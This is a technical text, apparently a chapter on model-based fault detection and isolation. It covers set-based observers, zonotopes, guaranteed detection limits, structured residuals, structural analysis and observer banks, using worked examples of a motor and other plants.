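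Suppose the detector for the motor averages 25 innovations from the observer with a gain of 0.4. With noise alone, a false-alarm probability of 0.001 requires a threshold of about 0.04. If the true coefficient may be as low as 0.88, the model error can add up to 0.033 u, so the threshold becomes 0.04 + 0.033 u. The table shows how large a fault must be before its average effect reaches the threshold, assuming the coefficient is actually 0.9.

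| Command u | Threshold | Loss of actuator effect | Speed sensor reads too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 37% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 24% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 19% | 1.9 |

The widening threshold avoids the false alarms that a fixed one gives at high commands, but it misses smaller faults. At u = 1, a fixed threshold of 0.04 would detect an actuator loss of 21%. Actuator losses become easier to detect at high commands because their effect also grows with the command, but losses below one sixth never reach the threshold. A sensor offset does not grow with the command, so larger offsets go undetected as the motor runs faster.

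The threshold must also follow the command at the right speed. If it falls as soon as the command does, the model error that remains in the observer can cause a false alarm. If it stays high too long, the detector reacts late to a fault that begins just after a maneuver. Designers can filter the command so that the threshold decays no faster than the observer's error.

A detector for a certified controller should widen its threshold to allow for the same range of model errors that the proof covers. If the proof holds for every coefficient from 0.88 to 0.92, the detector can tolerate any residual that those values could produce and raise an alarm for anything larger.

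## Observers that track sets of possible states

Statistical thresholds require a probability distribution for the noise, and a small unmodeled bias can multiply their false alarms. For a set-based observer, the designer specifies hard limits on the noise, the disturbances and the model error, but assumes nothing about how likely each value within those limits is. The observer tracks the set of all states consistent with the model, the limits and the measurements so far, and uses it to compute every reading the sensors could give next.

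A reading outside the predicted set proves that the model and its limits cannot both be correct, which is what model invalidation requires. As long as the limits hold, the detector cannot raise a false alarm.

### One step of the observer

Suppose the motor's command is 1, the disturbance w never exceeds 0.01 in size, and the sensor noise v never exceeds 0.02. The observer's current set of possible speeds runs from 0.95 to 1.05.

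The observer first propagates this interval through the model. Multiplying both ends by 0.9 and adding 0.1 gives 0.955 to 1.045. The disturbance widens this to 0.945 to 1.055, and with sensor noise the next reading must lie between 0.925 and 1.075. A reading of 0.90 would therefore trigger the alarm. If the sensor reads 1.05, the true speed is between 1.03 and 1.07. The observer keeps only the speeds that also lie in the predicted interval of 0.945 to 1.055, so the next step starts from 1.03 to 1.055.

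With one state variable, this calculation is exact. With several, the exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the observer uses a simpler, larger shape that is certain to contain it. A reading outside this shape still proves that something is wrong, so the approximation causes no false alarms. But the shape may also include readings that the healthy machine could never produce, and the observer misses faults that lead to those readings.

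### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest shape is a box, which has one interval for each state variable. Boxes take little computation but fit badly when the dynamics rotate the set. Suppose each time step rotates the state by 45 degrees, roughly as the angle and angular speed of a swinging pendulum change together. A square set of states rotates without growing, but the observer must enclose it in an upright box 1.41 times as wide, then repeat this with the larger box at the next step. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

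A zonotope avoids most of it. It is the set of points

c + G ξ, with every entry of ξ between −1 and 1

where c is the center and the columns of G are called generators. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. To propagate a zonotope through a linear model, the observer multiplies c and G by the matrix A and adds the effect of the command to c. A rotation then simply turns the generators. To add an uncertainty, the observer appends a column to G.

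Suppose the carriage's position and speed are each known to within 0.1. The generators, written as (position, speed), are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). One step turns the second into (0.01, 0.09), because a carriage that was faster than estimated is now further along than estimated. The disturbance adds a third generator, (0, 0.01). A box around the result, with half-widths of 0.11 and 0.10, would lose the link between speed and position.

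Every step adds generators, so the observer must regularly reduce the zonotope's order, which is the number of generators per state variable. It usually replaces the smallest generators with a box that contains them, which brings back a little of the wrapping effect.

A measurement with bounded noise confines the state to a strip, but the part of a zonotope inside a strip is generally not a zonotope. The observer must therefore enclose that part in a new zonotope, which includes some states that the measurement has ruled out. Constrained zonotopes avoid this by adding linear equations that ξ must satisfy. They can represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides, so the intersection is exact, but the equations accumulate as well. *ZETA* (Rego, Scott and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with routines for reducing the number of generators and equations. In a demonstration, the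 library reduces a constrained zonotope from 47 generators and 15 equations to four generators and two equations, and the result fits more tightly than that of CORA, another toolbox.

Some methods avoid intersections by running an ordinary observer and bounding its error. *Interval Estimation for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Systems by Zonotope Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a class of nonlinear plants, using a zonotope to bound the error. Interval observers run two coupled copies of the observer, one for the upper limit of each state variable and one for the lower. According to *Time-Invariant Polytopic and Interval Observers for Uncertain Linear Systems via Non-Square Transformation* (Zhu, Pati and Yong, 2025), interval observers are often complex to design because the error equation usually has to be stable and keep positive errors positive. Zhu and colleagues remove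 the second requirement by changing coordinates, which sometimes adds state variables.

### Faults that the detector must find

The motor's observer with a gain of 0.4 shows what the guarantee costs. Its error follows

e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + w(k) − 0.4 v(k)

In the worst case, w and v always push the error in the same direction. The largest possible error E then satisfies E = 0.5 E + 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02, which gives E = 0.036. The residual also contains the latest sensor noise, which can add up to 0.02, so a healthy motor's residual stays within 0.056 of zero once the initial error has died away.

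An actuator loss of d shifts the residual by −0.2 d. If the loss is 10%, the residual can lie anywhere from −0.076 to 0.036, so it crosses the limit of −0.056 only if the noise pushes it far enough down. Detection is certain only when the whole range lies below −0.056, which requires 0.2 d to exceed twice 0.056, a loss of more than 56%. The factor of two is typical. For plants whose state varies in space as well as time, a theorem in *Fault Detection and Isolation of Uncertain Nonlinear Parabolic PDE Systems* (2022) guarantees detection if the fault exceeds twice the sum of two uncertainty bounds for long enough.

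The guarantee describes the worst case, in which the disturbance and the noise always take the values least favorable to detection. If both instead vary independently and uniformly within their limits, a loss of only 20% pushes the residual past −0.056 in about one sample in seven, so the detector will probably find the loss within a second, although this is not guaranteed.

A test that uses the readings jointly can guarantee more. In *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Harirchi and Ozay (2016) check whether any sequence of states, noise and parameter values within the limits could have produced the recorded inputs and readings. If none could, the data invalidate the model. This check doesn't require a list of possible faults. For the motor, it is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. For machines that switch between hidden operating modes,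 the problem also contains integer variables.

With a model of the fault, engineers can also calculate in advance the longest time detection could take. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no sequence of T inputs and readings could come from both the healthy and the faulty model. The detector then keeps the same guarantee if it checks only the latest T readings. For the motor at a constant command of 1, an actuator loss of 56% is T-detectable with 4 readings, a loss of 30% with 10 and a loss of 25% with 22. For losses of 24% or less, no number of readings is enough, because suitable noise can hide the fault forever.

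The residual limit does worse, at 56%, because each correction adds sensor noise to the estimate and the limit has to allow for the worst noise every time. With a gain of zero, the limit would also reach 24%, though more slowly, but a zero gain can't be used if the plant is unstable.

### What wider bounds cost

These figures assume a coefficient of exactly 0.9. If the true value may differ by up to 0.02, the error can add as much as 0.02 to the disturbance at speeds up to 1, so the designer must raise the disturbance limit from 0.01 to 0.03. The table also includes a limit of 0.05, which covers the same coefficient error at speeds up to 2.

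| Disturbance limit | Largest healthy residual | Actuator loss that the residual limit must reveal | Actuator loss that the exact test must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.056 | above 56% | above 24% |
| 0.03 | 0.096 | above 96% | above 64% |
| 0.05 | 0.136 | none | none |

Each 0.01 added to the disturbance limit raises the smallest loss that the detector is guaranteed to find by 20 percentage points. At a limit of 0.05, the detector could miss even a complete loss of the actuator at u = 1. If the limit is too small for the motor's speed, the coefficient error causes false alarms, as it did with a fixed threshold.

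For a certified controller, some missed faults are harmless. Suppose the proof allows any disturbance up to 0.03 and the coefficient is actually 0.9. At u = 1, an actuator loss of 20% acts like a disturbance of 0.02, which together with the real disturbance stays within 0.03, so the proof still applies and no alarm is needed. A larger loss can violate the proof's assumption, but the exact test is guaranteed to detect only losses above 64%. A 50% loss may therefore invalidate the proof without raising an alarm, unless engineers apply a test input that separates the healthy and faulty sets, as described later with observer banks.

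### Comparison with statistical detectors

In *Comparison of Advanced Set-Based Fault Detection Methods*, Mu, Yang and Scott tested five set-based detectors against two conventional ones on simulations of a continuous chemical reactor, a batch reactor and a sewer system. One conventional detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which learns the normal spread of the readings from historical data. The other applies a sequential test to the innovations of an extended Kalman filter, which linearizes the model around its latest estimate.

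As long as the noise stayed within its limits, the set-based detectors raised no false alarms, but both conventional detectors raised them fairly often in the continuous reactor. The difference was largest for the same kind of error as in the motor example. One reaction-rate coefficient could lie between 10 and 50, and the Kalman filter assumed an average of 30. When the true value stayed at 40, the filter's errors all had the same sign, and its test statistic grew until it raised a clear false alarm. The set-based detectors were unaffected because 40 is within the limits. Mu and colleagues conclude that the filter is unusable when a constant parameter is uncertain.

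The conventional detectors found most faults sooner than the set-based ones. When the concentration of the reactor's feed fell to half its normal value, PCA raised an alarm after 0.45 minutes, the Kalman filter after 0.57 and the best set-based detector after 1.47. The other four set-based detectors did not find this fault reliably. PCA detected a leak in the sewer system after 210 seconds and the best set-based detector after 2,850 seconds, while the other four missed it.

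The best detector was sensitive because its boxes were tighter. Ordinary interval arithmetic treats a variable that appears twice in an equation as if it could have a different value each time. In a small example, this gives a lower limit of −0.06 for a quantity that cannot be negative. The better method calculates each lower limit only from states on the lower face of the box, which raises the limit in the example to zero. It also tracks redundant quantities, such as the sum of two state variables, to tighten the limits further.

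In the batch reactor simulation, one rate coefficient had a permitted range of 16 to 160. When it fell to 8, the Kalman filter reacted immediately, but no set-based detector found the fault, because the range was so wide that a value of 8 was only slightly outside it by comparison. When a sensor became noisier without any shift in its average, all the set-based detectors found the fault quickly, while the Kalman filter's statistic did not rise clearly above its threshold.

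The guarantee also depends on the noise staying within its assumed limits. Mu and colleagues repeated the reactor test with Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and set the detectors' limits at three standard deviations. The best set-based detector raised false alarms in 12% of fault-free runs. Each noise variable had a nearly 90% chance of leaving its range at least once in the 800 steps of a run, so the detector's boxes must have been somewhat larger than necessary.

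After such an alarm, the observer no longer has a set guaranteed to contain the state. The motor's observer can restart from the next reading, plus or minus 0.02. For nonlinear plants with unmeasured state variables, Mu and colleagues knew of no method for restarting and considered this a serious obstacle to practical use.

### Computing cost

Speed is rarely a problem for small plants. In *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, Holzinger and Althoff (2026) ran 14 observers on two simulated plants, each in two versions. The plants were the Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear test problem) and a chain of water tanks. The table shows how many observers completed 100 steps and the range of their average computing times.

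| Plant | State variables | Observers that finished | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, mildly nonlinear | 2 | 14 | 2–27 ms |
| Oscillator, strongly nonlinear | 2 | 10 | 2–33 ms |
| 6 tanks | 6 | 12 | 2–95 ms |
| 30 tanks | 30 | 3 | 195–1,256 ms |

One of the three observers that succeeded on the 30 tanks was too slow for the plant's half-second sampling interval. Several others failed because their sets grew to include negative water levels, for which the model's square roots have no real value. An observer whose set keeps growing stops being useful for fault detection well before it fails, because almost any reading fits inside the set. An observer related to the best detector in the comparison by Mu and colleagues gave the tightest limits for the 30 tanks.

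Some software also weakens the guarantee slightly to save time. Computers round every calculation, so a rigorous interval method must round its lower limits down and its upper limits up. Rego and colleagues left this rounding out of ZETA's interval arithmetic. The resulting errors are normally tiny compared with sensor noise, but the sets are no longer strictly guaranteed to contain the true state.

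### Where the bounds come from

Pons, Jauberthie and colleagues (2008), in *Interval analysis based learning for fault model identification*, suggest taking some error limits from manufacturers' data for electronic parts. Working with Airbus, they used bounded errors to identify unwanted oscillations in a simulated control surface. Their algorithm starts with a box of possible amplitudes and frequencies, splits it repeatedly, and discards every piece that cannot fit the data. For a sine wave of 1 degree at 0.5 Hz, the remaining pieces clustered around the true values. When the algorithm assumed a triangular wave instead, it discarded the whole box within a few iterations, proving that no triangular wave in the search range fitted the data within the error limits.

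Data sheets don't give a limit for unmodeled dynamics, so engineers have to estimate it from recorded behavior. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, keep the engineer's model and use a linear program to find small uncertainty sets with which the model covers all the recorded runs. "Covers" can have several meanings. Reachset conformance requires only that each reading lie in the set of outputs the model could reach at that time, whereas trace conformance requires the model to reproduce the whole sequence of readings. A set-based detector needs trace conformance because it tests the whole sequence and could otherwise raise a false alarm.

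For runs that engineers have not recorded, the guarantee of no false alarms becomes a limit on their probability. For example, if an engineer sets the limit at the largest disturbance seen in 99 independent runs, another run under the same conditions will exceed it with a probability of at most 1%, whatever the distribution. Lützow and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for their much more general models.

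More data can also make the sets smaller and the detector more sensitive. In *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026), refining both the model and the disturbance set reduced the area of the final reachable set by 55%. The guarantee again holds only with high probability. The sets stopped shrinking at a size determined by the disturbance itself.

These probabilities apply only to runs under the same conditions as the recorded ones. If engineers record the motor at u = 1 while its true coefficient is 0.88, the model error looks like a constant disturbance of about −0.017. At u = 3 the error is −0.05, which engineers would have no reason to expect from the recorded runs. If the actuator was already weak during the recording, the permitted behavior includes that weakness.

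Engineers can still detect such an error from the identified set before the detector is in use. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) identifies disturbance sets for a cart with a pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor from one-step residuals, and gives each set a center and a half-width for every state variable. In the cart's two scenarios with zero-mean noise, the centers were negligible compared with the half-widths. A center of −0.017 for the motor would therefore be a warning, like fault-free residuals that do not average to zero. Engineers can also check whether the identified set fits inside the disturbance set assumed in the controller's proof. If it does not, the proof does not cover behavior that the motor has already shown.

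## Isolating the failed assumption with structured residuals

A reading outside the predicted set proves that the model or one of its limits is wrong, but does not identify which part. To find it, engineers compute several residuals, each from a different subset of the model's equations. A residual computed without a certain equation does not respond when that equation fails, so the pattern of alarms narrows down where the error is. In *Structured Fault Diagnosis in Mildly Nonlinear Systems*, Gertler and Staroswiecki (2002) use the term structured residuals for sets in which each residual responds to some faults and not to others.

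### Three residuals for the motor

Suppose the motor has two speed sensors. Writing a(k) for what the actuator actually delivers and leaving out noise, the model has four equations, each with an assumption behind it:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.1 a(k) (the coefficients are right)

a(k) = u(k) (the actuator delivers what the controller commands)

y₁(k) = x(k) (speed sensor 1 is accurate)

y₂(k) = x(k) (speed sensor 2 is accurate)

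They give three residuals. One compares the sensors with each other, and the other two compare the dynamics with each sensor in turn:

r₁(k) = y₁(k) − y₂(k)

r₂(k+1) = y₁(k+1) − 0.9 y₁(k) − 0.1 u(k)

r₃(k+1) = y₂(k+1) − 0.9 y₂(k) − 0.1 u(k)

A fault signature matrix has a row for each residual and a column for each fault. An entry is 1 if the fault affects the residual and 0 if it cannot.

| Residual | Dynamics error | Sensor 1 fault | Sensor 2 fault |
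|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is the signature of one fault. The signatures are 0 1 1 for a dynamics error, 1 1 0 for a fault in sensor 1 and 1 0 1 for a fault in sensor 2. Because the signatures differ, the pattern of alarms can show which of the three faults occurred. Jung, a diagnosis researcher at Linköping University, notes that isolation would be trivial if each residual responded to only one fault, but that in many applications residuals respond to several.

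The dynamics column covers both a weak actuator and a wrong coefficient, since r₂ and r₃ use both the actuator equation and the equation of motion, and r₁ uses neither. No other residual from these four equations can separate the two faults. The actuator's output a appears only in those two equations, so without a(k) = u(k), the equation of motion can be used to calculate a but not to check anything. Gertler and Staroswiecki give the general rule that two faults cannot be isolated from each other if their effects on the state are proportional. The two faults here have the same signature, but switching the motor off would still reveal a difference in how the residuals change over time, as Beard's analysis showed.

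A sensor on the actuator's output, such as a torque sensor on the motor shaft, solves the problem by adding a fifth equation, yₐ(k) = a(k), and three more residuals.

| Residual | What it compares | Wrong coefficient | Weak actuator | Speed sensor 1 | Speed sensor 2 | Actuator sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | The two speed sensors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ | Speed sensor 1 and the dynamics, given the command | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
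| r₃ | Speed sensor 2 and the dynamics, given the command | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₄ | The actuator sensor and the command | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₅ | Speed sensor 1 and the dynamics, given the actuator sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₆ | Speed sensor 2 and the dynamics, given the actuator sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A weak actuator now triggers r₄ and leaves r₅ and r₆ at zero, while a wrong coefficient does the opposite. Engineers can tell any two single faults apart with just four of the six residuals, such as r₁, r₂, r₄ and r₆.

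### Finding the testable parts of a large model

An engineer can find these residuals by hand for five equations, but industrial models are much larger. *Structural methods for analysis and design of large-scale diagnosis systems* (Frisk and Krysander, 2017) mentions a cooling system in the Gripen fighter aircraft whose model has between 1,000 and 10,000 equations. Structural analysis makes such models manageable by ignoring the numbers and recording only which unknowns appear in which equations.

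This record is a graph with a node for each equation and each unknown, and a line joining each equation to every unknown it contains. An algorithm looks for a matching, which pairs equations with unknowns so that none appears in more than one pair. The equation in each pair can be used to calculate the unknown. The motor with three sensors has five equations and two unknowns, x and a (x(k) and x(k+1) count as one unknown). If speed sensor 1 supplies x and the command supplies a, the other three equations remain as checks.

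The Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition uses a largest possible matching between equations and unknowns to divide the model into three parts. The overdetermined part has more equations than unknowns, the exactly determined part has just enough equations to calculate its unknowns, and the underdetermined part has too few. Only the overdetermined part contains redundancy, so only faults in its equations are detectable.

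A model with more equations than unknowns can still have faults that go undetected. *MSO Sets and MTES for Dummies* (Glotin, Travé-Massuyès and Chanthery, 2024) gives an example with six equations and five unknowns. Four of the equations are overdetermined, but one is underdetermined because two of its unknowns appear in no other equation. A fault in that equation would go undetected.

The smallest testable pieces are the minimally overdetermined sets. Each has exactly one more equation than unknowns and contains no smaller overdetermined set. The motor has six, one for each residual in the table. *An Efficient Algorithm for Finding Minimal Overconstrained Subsystems for Model-Based Diagnosis* (Krysander, Åslund and Nyberg, 2008) presents an algorithm that finds these sets by removing one equation at a time and recalculating the overdetermined part until only one spare equation remains. It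 groups equations whose removal has the same effect, so it finds each set only once. On a truck engine model with 126 equations, it found all 1,419 sets in less than half a second.

The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of spare equations. The car engine model in the Fault Diagnosis Toolbox's *Use-case*, a guide to software for these calculations, has 94 equations, only four of them spare, and 4,496 minimal sets. Most of these sets are redundant for diagnosis because they respond to the same faults as other sets or to more faults than necessary. In *A Structural Algorithm for Finding Testable Sub-models and Multiple Fault Isolability Analysis*, Krysander, Åslund and Frisk therefore search only for sets that respond to as few faults as possible. In a truck engine model with 532 equations, this reduced 1,436 sets to 32, and six of those were enough to isolate every single fault.

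Engineers can turn a set into a residual by solving its equations one after another or by building an observer from them. Differentiating measurements amplifies noise, and only 206 of the 4,496 sets in the car engine model can be solved without doing so. In *From Structural Analysis to Observer-Based Residual Generation for Fault Detection*, Pröll, Lunze and Jarmolowitz (2018) derive a condition under which an observer can use the overdetermined part of a linear model.

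### Isolability and sensor placement

Before designing any residuals, engineers can use the decomposition to check whether fault A can be isolated from fault B. They remove the equation that B violates and recalculate the overdetermined part. If that part still contains A's equation, some set of equations is sensitive to A but not to B. In the motor without the actuator sensor, removing a(k) = u(k) leaves only the two speed sensor equations in the overdetermined part. The equation of motion drops out, so a wrong coefficient in that equation cannot be isolated from a weak actuator.

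A set of residuals can isolate fault B from fault A without being able to isolate A from B. This happens when one residual responds to both faults and another responds only to B, because a small B might trigger only the first residual, as A does.

The same method shows where to add sensors. Frisk and Krysander analyze an electric motor with sensors for current, speed and torque, in which a change in electrical resistance can't be distinguished from a fault in the current sensor. Adding a second current sensor, or a sensor for either the motor's own torque or the load torque, would separate these faults. They also show that a fault in an added sensor is automatically detectable and can be isolated from the faults that were already detectable.

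These answers describe the best case, because structural analysis considers which variables appear in each equation but not their coefficients. For example, the position equation, position sensor and speed sensor of the carriage from earlier sections form a minimally overdetermined set, so a constant offset in the position sensor is structurally detectable. But the offset cancels in the residual, as the section on parity relations explained. If position carried over from one step to the next with a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 1, a tenth of the offset would remain, even though the graph would be the same. Pröll and colleagues describe structural detectability as necessary but not sufficient for detecting a fault in practice.

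The way engineers write the equations can also change the result of structural analysis. In Frisk and Krysander's electric motor model, torque is the difference between motor torque and load torque. Substituting this difference for the torque everywhere gives a mathematically equivalent model, but the analysis then wrongly shows the resistance fault and the current sensor fault as isolable from each other. This happens because the graph does not record that the two unknown torques occur only as a difference. Frisk and Krysander therefore recommend manipulating the equations as little as possible before the analysis. Structural analysis can also miss redundancy. If two sensors both measure x₁ + x₂, the graph shows two equations with two unknowns and nothing to check, although the readings should always be equal.

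The graph also leaves out noise. Engineers ran seven residuals on measurements from a real car engine with a faulty air-flow sensor. Four should have responded to the fault, but one did not because the fault was too small compared with the noise.

### From faulty parts to failed assumptions

Krysander, Åslund and Frisk point out that engineers can write a model as a list of conditional statements, such as "if component 1 is OK, this equation holds". The mathematics also works if the condition is an assumption in the proof for a certified controller, such as "the coefficient is 0.9". Fault isolation then means finding the assumption that failed, and the same algorithms show in advance which assumptions can be tested and which can be told apart.

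Model validation usually stops at rejecting a model, but *An Observer-based Approach to Modeling Error Identification* (1998) describes a method for finding the error so that engineers can correct it. The method compares experimental data with simulations of the invalid model. An observer designed from that model generates a vector signal in which each modeling error produces a recognizable feature.

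One assumption may affect several equations. The mass of a pendulum's rod, for example, may appear in one equation for inertia and another for gravity. Frisk and Krysander handle such faults by introducing a new variable and one extra equation. An engineer can likewise treat the mass m as an unknown and add the equation m = 1.2 kg, labeled "the mass is right". A residual computed without this equation then does not depend on the assumed mass.

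More detailed labels do not by themselves give a more detailed diagnosis. The motor's equation of motion assumes that the friction and inertia values are correct and that there is no extra load. An engineer could label these assumptions separately, but without further measurements they would all have the same signature. To distinguish a heavier load from extra friction, the engineer would need to measure one of them or compare how the residuals develop as the motor changes speed.

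### Two rules for interpreting alarms

Engineers need a rule for turning residual alarms into a diagnosis. Column matching compares the whole pattern of alarms with the columns of the signature matrix. It treats a residual that raises no alarm as evidence that every fault with a 1 in that row is absent. Cordier, Dague and colleagues call this the exoneration assumption in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, and note that control engineers usually make it implicitly.

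Consistency-based diagnosis, which comes from artificial intelligence research, uses only the residuals that fired, so a silent residual does not rule out the failure of any assumption. The set of assumptions behind a fired residual is called a conflict, and at least one of them must be false. A diagnosis is a set of failed assumptions that includes at least one from every conflict. Engineers usually prefer diagnoses from which no assumption can be removed without leaving a conflict uncovered.

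A weak fault in the motor shows why this matters. Suppose the engineer uses only r₁ and r₂. The three faults still have different signatures: 0 1 for a dynamics error, 1 1 for sensor 1 and 1 0 for sensor 2. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The process noise, which affects r₂ but not r₁, again has 0.44 times the variance of the sensor noise. Each threshold is three standard deviations of its residual, about 0.21 for r₁ and 0.23 for r₂. Sensor 1 now drifts slowly until it reads 0.4 too high.

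The full error of 0.4 appears in r₁, which exceeds its threshold in more than 99% of samples. But r₂ subtracts 0.9 times the previous reading, which contains almost the same error, so only 0.04 remains and r₂ exceeds its threshold in fewer than 1% of samples. The pattern is therefore nearly always 1 0. Column matching rules out sensor 1 and identifies sensor 2 as faulty, so a controller that acted on this diagnosis would rely on sensor 1, which is the faulty one. Consistency-based diagnosis gives "sensor 1 or sensor 2", which is less specific but correct. If a longer average later brings r₂ above its threshold as well, a fault in sensor 1 is the only single fault that explains both alarms.

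With r₃ included, the pattern would be 1 0 0, which matches no column. Cordier and colleagues note that control engineers generally choose the closest signature instead of requiring an exact match, but here the two sensors' signatures are equally close.

Small faults often leave residuals below their thresholds, so Nyberg and Frisk recommend replacing most of the 1s in the matrix with Xs. An X means that the fault may or may not trigger the residual. A 1 is still appropriate where a fault is certain to trigger an alarm.

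Even without noise, the physics may require an X. In one of their examples, a test compares the measured air flow into an engine with a value calculated from the throttle angle and the manifold pressure. Below 53 kPa, pressure no longer affects the flow, so a faulty pressure sensor may have no effect on the test.

Residuals also respond at different speeds. Frisk and Krysander simulate a fault that begins at 2 seconds and triggers one residual at 2.5 seconds and another at 6. Between 2.5 and 6 seconds, column matching finds no matching fault, while consistency-based diagnosis gives two candidates, one of which is correct.

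A weakness of consistency-based diagnosis is that it treats every alarm as proof of a fault. Suppose speed sensor 2 fails, so r₁ and r₃ fire, and noise then causes a false alarm in r₂. Because r₂ does not depend on sensor 2 working, a fault in that sensor alone can no longer explain all three alarms, and the correct diagnosis disappears from the list of single faults. The rule therefore needs either thresholds that rarely give false alarms or a method that assigns probabilities to the candidate diagnoses, as a later section describes.

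### Several faults at once

Two faults together normally trigger every residual that either would trigger alone, so engineers can build the signature of a pair by combining their columns. With r₁, r₂ and r₃, any two faults among sensor 1, sensor 2 and the dynamics give 1 1 1. This pattern shows that at least two of the three are faulty, but not which ones.

Faults can also cancel each other out in some residuals. Cordier and colleagues use a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier should output 6. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both totals should be 12. Observers see only the inputs and the two totals, which are 10 and 12.

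Under column matching, a correct second total means that every component behind it is healthy, so the fault must be in multiplier 1, the first adder, or both. But the totals would also be 10 and 12 if multiplier 2 had output 4 and multiplier 3 had output 8. Consistency-based diagnosis includes this explanation, and another in which multiplier 2 outputs 4 and the second adder adds 2 too much. Cordier and colleagues prove that the two rules give the same diagnoses if they make the same assumptions about whether faults always show and whether they can cancel each other out. *Conflicts Versus Analytical Redundancy Relations*, a longer version of their work, adds necessary and sufficient conditions.

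The important case for the motor is a common fault in both speed sensors, as at Perpignan. Suppose both sensors freeze at 1 and the command then rises to 3. Their readings still agree, so r₁ stays at zero, while r₂ and r₃ both shift to −0.2. The resulting pattern, 0 1 1, matches the column for a dynamics error. Consistency-based diagnosis gives three minimal explanations: a wrong coefficient, a weak actuator, or faults in both sensors. Engineers who prefer the explanation with the fewest faults would still dismiss the sensors, even though a common cause such as ice can affect both.

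### Faults that nobody listed

Column matching needs a column for every fault, and a fault that nobody anticipated may match the column of a different one. Consistency-based diagnosis needs only a description of correct behavior. If a rope winds around the motor's shaft, the equation of motion fails, and the diagnosis includes that equation among the candidates even if no engineer anticipated this fault. The diagnosis does not explain what happened, but for a certified controller it may be enough to know that the equation used in its proof may not hold.

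Structured residuals can isolate a failed assumption only if that assumption has its own equation. Suppose an engineer models a pipe with a single variable for its flow and a meter at each end. A leak makes the meters disagree, and both rules indicate a faulty meter, because using a single variable already assumes that all the fluid reaches the far end. If the engineer instead uses separate variables for inflow and outflow and adds an equation that sets them equal, "no leak" becomes a labeled assumption. A leak is then a possible explanation alongside a fault in either meter, and a third measurement, such as pressure, may distinguish between them.

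## Observer banks and multiple-model estimation

Engineers can also isolate a fault by running several observers at once, each using a different set of sensors. A faulty sensor then disturbs only the observers that use it, so engineers can identify that sensor from the pattern of residuals.

In the dedicated observer scheme, which Robert Clark proposed in 1978, each observer uses a single sensor. In the generalized observer scheme, which Paul Frank proposed in the 1980s, each observer uses every sensor but one. The table shows which residuals respond if the motor has three speed sensors. In the dedicated scheme, residual 1 comes from the observer that uses only sensor 1, and in the generalized scheme, it comes from the observer that leaves out sensor 1.

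| Fault | Dedicated scheme, residuals 1, 2, 3 | Generalized scheme, residuals 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Sensor 3 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 |
| Sensors 1 and 2 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| Dynamics error | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

A dynamics error triggers every residual in both schemes because all the observers share one model. In the generalized scheme, any two faulty sensors also trigger every residual, so it can isolate only one sensor fault at a time.

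A generalized bank is less likely than a dedicated bank to raise a false alarm. Frisk (1996), in *Model-based fault diagnosis applied to an SI-Engine*, points out that in a dedicated bank, a single residual that fires by mistake leads to a wrong diagnosis. In a generalized bank, engineers can choose the signature closest to the observed residuals, so more than half of the residuals must fire by mistake before a healthy machine looks faulty, or three out of five in a machine with five sensors.

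This protection has limits. The signatures of any two sensors differ in only two places, so after a fault, one wrong residual can produce a tie between them. The observers also share sensors, so a single corrupted reading can disturb four of the five at once.

Some machines lack the sensors these schemes need. Wang, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Improved sensor fault detection, isolation, and mitigation using multiple observers approach*, note that Clark's scheme assumes any single sensor can determine the whole state. On the carriage, the position sensor is enough but the speed sensor is not, because speed alone doesn't show where the carriage started. The generalized scheme fails there too, because no observer can work without the position sensor. Wang and colleagues call such a sensor critical. To check critical sensors, they run copies of the model in open loop and periodically reset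 them to the main observer's estimate. This doesn't work for an unstable plant such as the pendulum.

In an early study for the US Air Force, *Fault Tolerant Digital Flight Control with Analytical Redundancy*, Cunningham, Carlson and Hendrick (1977) designed filters for the A-7D attack aircraft. They concluded that, even in simulation, isolating a sensor fault was hard with a reasonable amount of computation when the aircraft had only one sensor of each kind. They recommended carrying two of each and using the filters to identify the faulty one when the two disagreed.

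### One Kalman filter for each hypothesis

The observers in a bank can also differ in their models instead of their sensors. In multiple-model adaptive estimation, each Kalman filter uses a model of the machine in a different condition, such as healthy or with a dead actuator. All the filters receive the same commands and sensor readings, and the filter whose model best matches the machine should have the smallest innovations relative to their predicted covariance.

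Bayes' rule turns the innovations into probabilities. If p_j(k) is the probability of hypothesis j after reading k, then

p_j(k) = f_j(k) p_j(k−1) / Σ_i f_i(k) p_i(k−1)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. For one sensor with Gaussian noise, the likelihood of the new reading under hypothesis j is

f_j = exp(−r_j² / 2S_j) / √(2π S_j)

where r_j is that filter's innovation and S_j the innovation variance it expects. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

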